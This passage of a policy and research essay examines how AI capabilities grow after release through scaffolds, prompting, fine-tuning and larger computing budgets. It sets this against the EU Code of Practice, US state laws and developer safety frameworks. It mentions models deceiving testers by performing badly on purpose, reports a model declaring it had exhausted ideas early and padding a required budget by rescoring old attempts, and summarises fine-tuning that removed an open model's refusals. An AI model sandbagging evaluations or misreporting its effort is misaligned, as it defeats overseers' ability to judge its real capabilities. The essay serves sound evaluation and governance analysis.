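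New York has copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same trigger for a new transparency report. An earlier version required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a standard that the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as narrower. For example, a disaster with a 2% chance of happening isn't probable, even though it may be foreseeable.

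The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although large developers can already register with the state. In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it has. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

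DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's financial regulator, unlike its California counterpart, has broad power to make further rules, which it might use to clarify what counts as a substantial modification. DWT also warns that the federal government may challenge both states' laws. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Whether a victim could sue the developer is a separate question of tort and product liability law.

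### Testing under the EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules on later gains are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

One model name can cover many configurations, so the Code's glossary defines "model" in signatories' systemic risk assessments as all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced version, the same version with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Versions can differ in their fine-tuning or tools.

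Recital (b) of the chapter adds that signatories should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available at inference time. This list covers most of what Goemans and colleagues call systems gain and inference gain, but it doesn't mention asset gain, such as a government's use of classified data.

Appendix 3.2 turns the principle into a standard for tests. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimize *under-elicitation*, which means getting less from the model than it can do, and to minimize the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by performing badly on purpose. The appendix mentions scaffolds, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and computing at test time. It also sets two minimum levels:

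- Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario.
- They must match the way people are expected to use the model. This includes scaffolds already in use with similar models, if the signatory knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

In the notation C(m, r, t), these minimums specify r, the actor's resources. A company that tested only with a bare prompt, as Meta did in the buffer overflow tests, would not meet them if the attackers in its scenario had debuggers. But the minimums barely specify t. The state of the art will have changed a year after the test. The Code also suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, while a model's users may have years to experiment with it.

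### Safety margins and written expectations

The Code deals with later gains mainly through a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers for most systemic risks in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

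Under-elicitation and later improvements need separate allowances, because the first concerns what a skilled person could already do with the model on the day of the test and the second concerns what people will learn afterward. One simple way to apply the margin would be to require

tested capability + allowance for under-elicitation + allowance for later gains < danger threshold

In the example of the 100 hacking tasks, suppose the danger threshold is 45 and the testers complete 20, which looks safe. If the two allowances together add 30, the total is 50, and the developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

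This formula is only an illustration. The Code gives no formula or numbers and requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Two companies with identical test results could choose margins of 5 and 30 and reach opposite decisions. Each would have to justify its margin in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

The Model Report must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which the company's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. This requirement is especially useful because it makes the company write down its expectations on a known date, before it sees what happens. Any later version must come with a record of changes. The AI Office can see if the company omits an obvious condition, such as a better scaffold becoming public.

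In their general safety frameworks, signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. If a risk is acceptable now but will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires them to act before going ahead, but "soon" is undefined.

### Monitoring and retesting under the Code

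Measure 3.5 requires signatories to gather information after release about what people can do with the model. Suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, paying people who find problems, and supporting public leaderboards. A company that did this well might find a dangerous scaffold on a hacking forum before anyone used it in an attack.

Signatories must also give suitable independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

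The monitoring duty ends when the company stops offering the model. For a closed model, this makes sense, because nobody outside the company can use it any more. But people can keep using their copies of an open-weight model, and each new scaffold may make those copies more capable.

Measure 1.2 adds lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that the company defines by time, user access, inference computing or other factors. These tests don't have to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3. This makes them easier to run, but a routine check after release may use weaker elicitation than the original tests and miss the gains it should detect. Under Measure 1.3, companies must also review the framework itself at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it inadequate, for example because a model has developed or is likely to develop materially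 changed capabilities.

Measure 7.6 requires a full reassessment when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include further post-training, additional tools, more inference computing, new ways of building the model into products, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. If the cause lies outside the company, the company must finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the cause. The deadline for responding to a scaffold built by an outsider therefore depends on when the company notices it, which makes the monitoring duty essential.

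Companies must also update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings let it do) have not changed. But a company can't know that its model's capabilities are unchanged unless it has looked for new ways to elicit them.

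The six-month duty also lapses when newer models become the company's most capable. After that, the company only has to respond to reasonable grounds for concern. This is a serious gap because the attackers in autumn 2026 were getting good results from older open models.

A company can skip some of the Code's requirements for a model that is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". If someone later finds a scaffold that makes the reference model dangerous, the reference model may lose that status, and every model that relied on the comparison may lose its exemption. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

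### What the companies promise

Company frameworks matter more now that California requires large developers to follow their own. Some early frameworks set fixed intervals for retesting models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever *effective compute*, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also called for a safety buffer so that warning tests would flag a model before it reached a dangerous level of capability.

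Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the interval between rounds of testing at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no better way to measure the effect of these methods. Its testers also informally forecast how much the results would improve with further training and elicitation before the next round.

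A new scaffold can improve capabilities without changing effective compute, so only the time-based testing intervals could reliably catch such a gain. OpenAI also promised to test as often as necessary to catch significant changes in capability. That commitment is broader, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether the company kept it. All three companies have since revised these documents.

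*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

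The assessment covers thresholds and safety margins under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17% and even the best practices combined would have earned only 39%. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds need margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly, and that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. Yet most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and many used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" to keep discretion over their most important decisions.

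These scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company may test its models thoroughly without having promised to, or promise to test them and fail to do so. But a regulator or court that wants to know what a company promised to do after release has to start from the document, and vague wording makes it hard to show that the company broke its promise.

Anthropic's score is also out of date. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect as version 3.0 in February, is organized around a roadmap of safety goals and a series of Risk Reports. Anthropic had revised it to version 3.4 by July. According to Anthropic's change log, an April revision allows its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to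 request external reviews of the Risk Reports and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers.

The Centre for the Governance of AI's commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. For judging later gains, regular dated reports have one advantage over a single assessment at release, since outsiders can compare what Anthropic expected at each date with what people later managed to do.

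The rules differ most in the last column of this table:

| Rule | Reference date | Configuration | Duty to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Not specified | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities | None in the definition itself |
| SB 53 | Not specified for risk; date of the statement for misleading claims | The model, including combinations with other software if it contributes materially | When the developer deploys a substantially modified version; yearly review of the framework |
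| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU Code of Practice | Date of assessment, with a margin for later gains | All versions that add to the risk, elicited as well as relevant attackers could manage | Before deliberate changes; on reasonable grounds for concern; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| First OpenAI framework (2023, since revised) | Each round of tests | The developer's model | When effective compute more than doubles, or as needed |
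| First Google DeepMind framework (2024, since revised) | Each round of tests, with a safety buffer | The developer's model, with progress in fine-tuning | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic policy 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | Each round of tests, with a forecast up to the next | The developer's model, with new elicitation methods | Every fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of new methods |

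## How much do prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning add after release?

The EU Code of Practice requires a safety margin for later gains but leaves its size to the developer. The right size depends on how much people can improve a model after its release. Measured gains range from nothing detectable to a doubling of the score or more. They depend heavily on the starting model, since a scaffold can improve a base model far more than a model already trained to use tools.

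### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a math test may be a much larger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain on a hacking test. To compare such gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement.

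Let P(C) be the score of an ordinary model trained with an amount of computation C, and P*(C) the score of the same model with some enhancement, such as a better prompt. C′ is the computation at which an ordinary model would reach the enhanced score:

P(C′) = P*(C)

The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the enhancement raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

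One example uses school math problems and two versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The smaller version, with 6.7 billion parameters (weights), wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognize correct solutions, chose the best. This combination beat the version with 175 billion parameters, which answered without such help. Both versions had trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about 26 times as much computation (175/6.7). Because the smaller version did better than the larger one, the help was worth more than a 26-fold increase in training computation.

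Training the second model took about 0.05% of the compute used in the original training run. But each answer then took about 200 times as much compute, because one model had to write 100 solutions and the other had to read them.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other enhancements:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
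|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| A scaffold that searches through possible programs | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
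| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a math benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Training on human examples and ratings | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.3% | 1 |

According to an Epoch AI summary, prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning typically improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. A limit on training computation can miss these gains. For example, a 20-fold gain would make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ on a given benchmark, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act.

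The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and used other researchers' published results, which may come from the benchmarks where each method helped most. Their estimate for step-by-step prompting fell sharply when they used data from a different family of models.

A huge gain in this unit may also mean only that more training hardly helps on the test used. When Davidson and colleagues had no direct comparison with a larger model, they assumed that multiplying computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one case, 200 times more computation added 20 points to a math score and a better way of checking solutions added 8 points, so they put the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the extra computation had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of about 69. For one math model the method gave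 a gain of 1.2 million, and they describe some of their figures of this kind as implausibly high.

A developer also can't multiply the gains together to estimate their combined effect. Multiplying the gains from worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and choosing among 100 solutions would give a total gain of over 6,000. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people combine enhancements for the same task, but they had too little data to estimate by how much.

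### What an outside team could add to GPT-4

Developers now apply several of the enhancements in the table before releasing a model. In March 2024 METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, tried to separate the effect of the developer's work from what an outside team could add. It used 195 moderately easy tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions.

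METR first ran different versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The base model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%. METR puts the increase at 26 percentage points, which is comparable to the effect of replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then kept the June version and worked on the scaffold. It rewrote the prompts and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings, so that the scaffold could generate eight possible actions at each step and take the best one. Success rose 8 points to 38%, but each score had a margin of error of about six points, so METR could not rule out that the gain was due to chance.

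METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. This would be good news for anyone relying on a safety margin. But METR had only limited access to GPT-4 for fine-tuning and left many obvious techniques untried, so a determined attacker might have gained more than 8 points. Its tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and a model trained thoroughly for office work may have more room for improvement in, say, weapons research. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which probably biased the results in the other direction by exaggerating the benefit of OpenAI's post-training.

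A bad scaffold can also reduce a model's performance. Two open-source scaffolds of the time did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. An evaluator using either one would have underestimated what an attacker could do with GPT-4 and a simple scaffold.

### Scaffold comparisons with newer models

METR's study is old, but *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found evidence against the prediction, registered in advance, that scaffolds matter less for newer models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which may require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace, an independent researcher, tested five models in each of three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts per question.

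The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses another. Another scaffold has the model write a full plan before it can use any tools. The most elaborate uses the same model as a planner, an actor that carries out the steps and a rater that reviews them.

On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was as follows, in percentage points:

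| Model | All attempts | Without attempts hit by a software fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The fault was in the software connection to Anthropic's models and caused some attempts to fail. Starace prefers the right-hand column, where Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Opus was the most capable Anthropic model in the study and had the largest gap. On the easier questions, the gaps were closer to the prediction, at 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and only 3 for Opus. Starace concludes that a score from a single scaffold is an estimate for that scaffold, not a property of the model, and that the gap won't necessarily shrink as models improve.

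The scaffold's structure probably accounts for only part of the 28 points. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds and no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the two more structured scaffolds had almost the same advantage over ReAct when used with Opus, so most of the gap is between ReAct and scaffolds that also had different tools. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. Most users would leave it on, and a written plan may help less when a model already reasons at length before acting.

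For a user, though, the tools are part of what a scaffold provides. Other researchers have found gaps of this size on different tasks. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of real programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. GLM-5.1's scores on SWE-Test differed by an even larger proportion between scaffolds.

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that two popular commercial scaffolds, built by Anthropic and OpenAI for their own models, had almost no effect compared with METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. To estimate the uncertainty, METR resampled its results many times. Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what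 would be expected by chance. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in 14.5% of the resamples.

A larger token budget hardly changed the result for Claude Code. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, while its tests ran without human help. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user present.

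METR compared scaffolds that competent engineers had already refined, so there may have been little left to gain, whereas Starace's ReAct was an unmodified default. If this explains the difference, an evaluator can get most of the available benefit by choosing a decent scaffold, and will often miss a lot by using the testing software's default. But no scaffold is best for every model. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop and GPT-5 in a more complicated scaffold with several roles. Starace found that more structure clearly helped the Claude models on hard questions but made no clear difference to GPT-5.5.

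### Getting a model to keep trying

Some gains come from changing how long a model persists with a task. In experiments in June 2026, Opus 4.6 had to find instructions that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. It could ask the judge for a limited number of scores. As researchers raised the limit, it used more scores but left a larger share of the allowed scores unused.

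General prompts and a modified scaffold roughly doubled the final results at every allowance tested. One addition to the prompt stated that the task was learnable and that near-perfect results were possible. With GPT-5.5 instead of Opus, that addition alone raised the result from 0.13 to 0.41 on the researchers' scale. The most useful scaffolds regularly cleared the model's working memory. One ended the session whenever the model submitted an answer, then started a new session with a summary of the work so far.

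Simply demanding more effort was less effective. When the scaffold rejected each submission and told the model to work harder, the model eventually wrote in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its allowance left on average. When the scaffold required the model to use 95% of its allowance, it used up the remainder by rescoring old attempts.

These experiments covered five hidden judges and one unusual kind of task, so the doubling may not carry over to hacking or biology. The prompt also stated that a good solution existed, which a user with a real problem may not know. Even so, the same weights gave very different results depending on whether the model stopped early, so an evaluator who accepts a model's statement that it has exhausted its options could underestimate what it can do.

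### When outsiders beat the developer's score

On some benchmarks, outside companies have built scaffolds that beat every result the model's developer had published. The best-known case is a scaffold that Poetiq, a small startup, built for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

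ARC Prize (2025), which organizes the benchmark, verified that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on its own and 54% with Poetiq's scaffold. Google had reported a score of around 45% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, its own enhanced version, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*.

ARC Prize classifies Poetiq's method as a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and uses the result to improve the next one. In these puzzles, the system can check a proposed rule against the example pairs before it answers. With this checking, the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31, so some of the gain came from using more computation.

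The developer had almost no time to anticipate the result. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Poetiq added Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 to its system within hours of their release. It could do this because it had already built the system around other models. A forecast based only on Google's own tests would have been out of date on the first day. But the EU Code now requires developers to test a new model in scaffolds they know are already used with similar models, and a developer that had done so might well have found a gain of this kind.

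Outside systems stayed ahead as models improved. IntuitionLabs reports that in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, while systems from Imbue and Confluence Lab scored 95.1% and 97.9%. The best outside system led Deep Think by about 13 points, compared with Poetiq's lead of about 9 points in 2025.

It isn't clear how much this matters outside the benchmark. A critic quoted in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* objected that Poetiq's method was specific to these puzzles. Poetiq replied that the puzzle solver is specialized but the broader system behind it is meant for general use. ARC Prize says the refinement scaffolds it has seen so far are domain-specific. It also suspects that developers' training data contains many similar puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's color codes in its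 reasoning without being told them. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer's published score can be far below what others will get, but weaker evidence about what others could do with the same model on a dangerous task.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards or improve it for a harmful purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

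Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers removed the model's refusals and then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's most effective methods.

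Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. The released model had scored zero on a test of long written answers about biological threats because it refused every question. The fine-tuned model scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing, so not all of that rise reflects new knowledge. The model still fell short of experts on tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

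In cybersecurity the gains were very small. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require attacks with many steps, the model succeeded only when the researchers gave it hints. Further attempts with other training data and a more elaborate scaffold added at most four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing seldom helped. The model mostly failed because of general problems, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on the general skills needed to avoid them.

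The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

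This is a better basis for a release decision than testing only the version that refuses, because it specifies an attacker with definite resources. But it covers only what that attacker could do in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the answer, although it carried out some of the biology tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit. The result applies to one model, now well over a year old. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the "High" level.

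### Where the gains are large and where they are small

The gains tend to be largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as math problems, programming and grid puzzles. On these tasks, a scaffold can reject bad attempts and try again, or a developer can reward good ones in training.

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a similar pattern when it compared models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. The developer does this training, so the improvement is not a post-release gain, but the comparison helps show which tasks benefit from more reasoning. Epoch AI estimated a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on math and science tests, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Models improved little or not at all at writing fiction or guessing a photograph's location. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined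 showed essentially no improvement.

Epoch AI suggests that models are harder to train on tasks with no clear right answer. It warns that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much reasoning helps in ordinary work.

A checkable answer doesn't guarantee a large gain. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, which have checkable answers, produced almost no improvement. The room for improvement also depends on how much the developer has already done. Scaffolds hardly change some measurements. Starace cites a study by Gringras of 62,808 test results from six models, in which scaffolds had only small effects on scores for safe behavior once the question format was the same.

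These differences make a single safety margin for all risks hard to justify. A program that searches for software flaws gets a clear signal when its target crashes and can try thousands of times. Someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait days to learn that a step went wrong.

### Why a new checkpoint is a different kind of change

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's results for a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute received after its original tests. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in its training. AISI tested the newer checkpoint on two cyber ranges, simulations of small company networks with no active defenses, where the attacker already has a way in. It completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before,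 in 3 of 10.

The success rates are uncertain because there were so few attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But completing "Cooling Tower" even once showed an ability that AISI had not seen in any earlier model.

Prompting can't turn one checkpoint into another. So if a new checkpoint does better than an old one, that doesn't disprove a forecast of what people would achieve with the old weights, and the improvement doesn't belong in an estimate of how much elicitation can achieve.

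If the scaffold changes at the same time as the weights, a tester needs four measurements to separate the two effects. Suppose that the scores on the 100 hacking tasks are:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 20 | 30 |
| New checkpoint | 35 | 55 |

The new scaffold adds 10 tasks to the old checkpoint's score and 20 to the new one's. Updating the checkpoint without changing the scaffold adds 15. Together, the two changes add 35 tasks, 10 more than the sum of their separate gains. A tester who saw only the first and last scores would know the total increase, but not how much the scaffold would have added without the update.

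### Does the base model set the limit?

Skeptics object that scaffolds matter less than all this suggests, because the base model limits what any of them can achieve. On this view, regulators should concentrate on the few companies that train the strongest models. Good evidence supports the premise. The Project Zero scaffold barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fine-tuning didn't fix the general weaknesses of gpt-oss. ARC Prize found that refinement loops work only if the underlying model already has knowledge of the subject.

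Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model remains important, and they want rules for scaffolds and systems to complement the rules for models. Their main reply is that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous result. They add that simple tools add less as models become more competent, while complex scaffolds can add more.

The evidence somewhat supports that last claim. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from enhancements, and ARC Prize reports that external refinement loops began to improve reliability meaningfully with the commercial models of late 2025. Starace's results are mixed, since Opus gained the most from structure on hard questions but GPT-5.5 gained little.

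The skeptics are probably right that an old, weak model will stay fairly weak whatever people build around it. That is reassuring only about models whose limits lie well below the danger threshold. If a model is close to the threshold, the developer can't tell from the existence of a limit whether the next scaffold will push the model past it. A better base model can also make an existing scaffold more dangerous without any further work on the scaffold.

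Developers will probably close part of the gap themselves. ARC Prize expects them to build general refinement methods into their products, and their own tests could then detect the effect before release. It expects outsiders to stay ahead on narrow tasks where they have specialist knowledge and a reliable way to check the answers. Finding flaws in a particular company's software is one such task.

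## How much capability does a small computing budget hide?

A model's score depends on how long the tester lets it work, even if its weights and scaffold stay the same. Every test has a stopping rule, usually a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. If a model needs 20 million tokens to find a software flaw and the limit is 10 million, it fails, and the results look the same as if it could never have found the flaw.

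AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, recommends replacing the single score with a *capability curve*, which plots success against the computing budget. A single score is one point on this curve, and if the curve is still rising there, the score is only a lower bound on what people could get from the model. METR (2026) also treats a score as a function of spending, measured in money, time or tokens. It usually draws the curve as flattening sooner for AI agents than for people, who make better use of extra time on most of today's tasks.

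Developers often publish a score without the computing budget used to achieve it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of published test results, including company announcements and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't give the number of attempts per task.

### Sharp steps and smooth curves

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) measured accuracy under different limits on how much text a model could write. On a single task, accuracy stayed near zero until the limit was high enough to fit a solution, then rose sharply and leveled off.

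A benchmark averages many of these steps. In the example of the 100 hacking tasks, a model might need 100,000 tokens for some tasks, a million for others and ten million for the hardest. Each increase in the budget brings a few more tasks within reach, so the average rises smoothly. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describe the overall pattern as a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

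success rate ≈ a + b log₁₀ T

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each tenfold increase in the token budget for one attempt adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. Under this pattern, going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds about as many points as going from 1 to 2 million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. The success rate has to level off eventually, because it can't exceed 100%.

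### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested how much larger budgets help in different subjects. Their study covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, each took five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath has expert-level math problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam has expert questions from many subjects.
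- TerminalBench has practical tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro has programming tasks from real software projects.
- HealthBench has clinical questions, with marking schemes written by doctors.

The other two benchmarks, with results from earlier AISI tests, were 71 hacking puzzles and the simulated network "The Last Ones".

The researchers used a simple ReAct loop and made three changes to the usual procedure. They raised the token limit to between 5 and 30 million per attempt on the main benchmarks. When the model's working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model so that the model could continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. To avoid endless repetition, the scaffold ended the attempt if another model judged three or more answers in a row to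 be equivalent.

Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the only reply to a submission was "Your answer has been saved". In the other, the scaffold showed the model whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

To draw the curve, the researchers recorded the best score sᵢ in each attempt i and the number of tokens κᵢ the model had used when it first reached that score. An attempt contributes

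Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all attempts. For example, if three of four attempts succeed, after 0.5, 3 and 8 million tokens, the curve stands at 25% for a budget of 1 million, 50% for 5 million and 75% for 10 million.

The gains below start from the upper end of each benchmark's usual budget and are averages over the six models and both conditions. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

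| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

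The small gain on TerminalBench understates the effect of a larger budget. The usual budget was already so large that the researchers raised it by only about a third, and for its size that increase helped nearly as much as the one on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget over 600 times larger added almost nothing.

The error ranges on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains. McFadyen and colleagues don't define these ranges in their table, but the ranges probably show how much the gain varied between models. If so, some models gained very little and others gained 20 points or more. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so each problem is worth more than 8 points. The averages are good evidence that a small budget can hide a lot of capability, but they don't reliably show how much it hides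 in any particular model.

### When has a curve leveled off?

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured its growth over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

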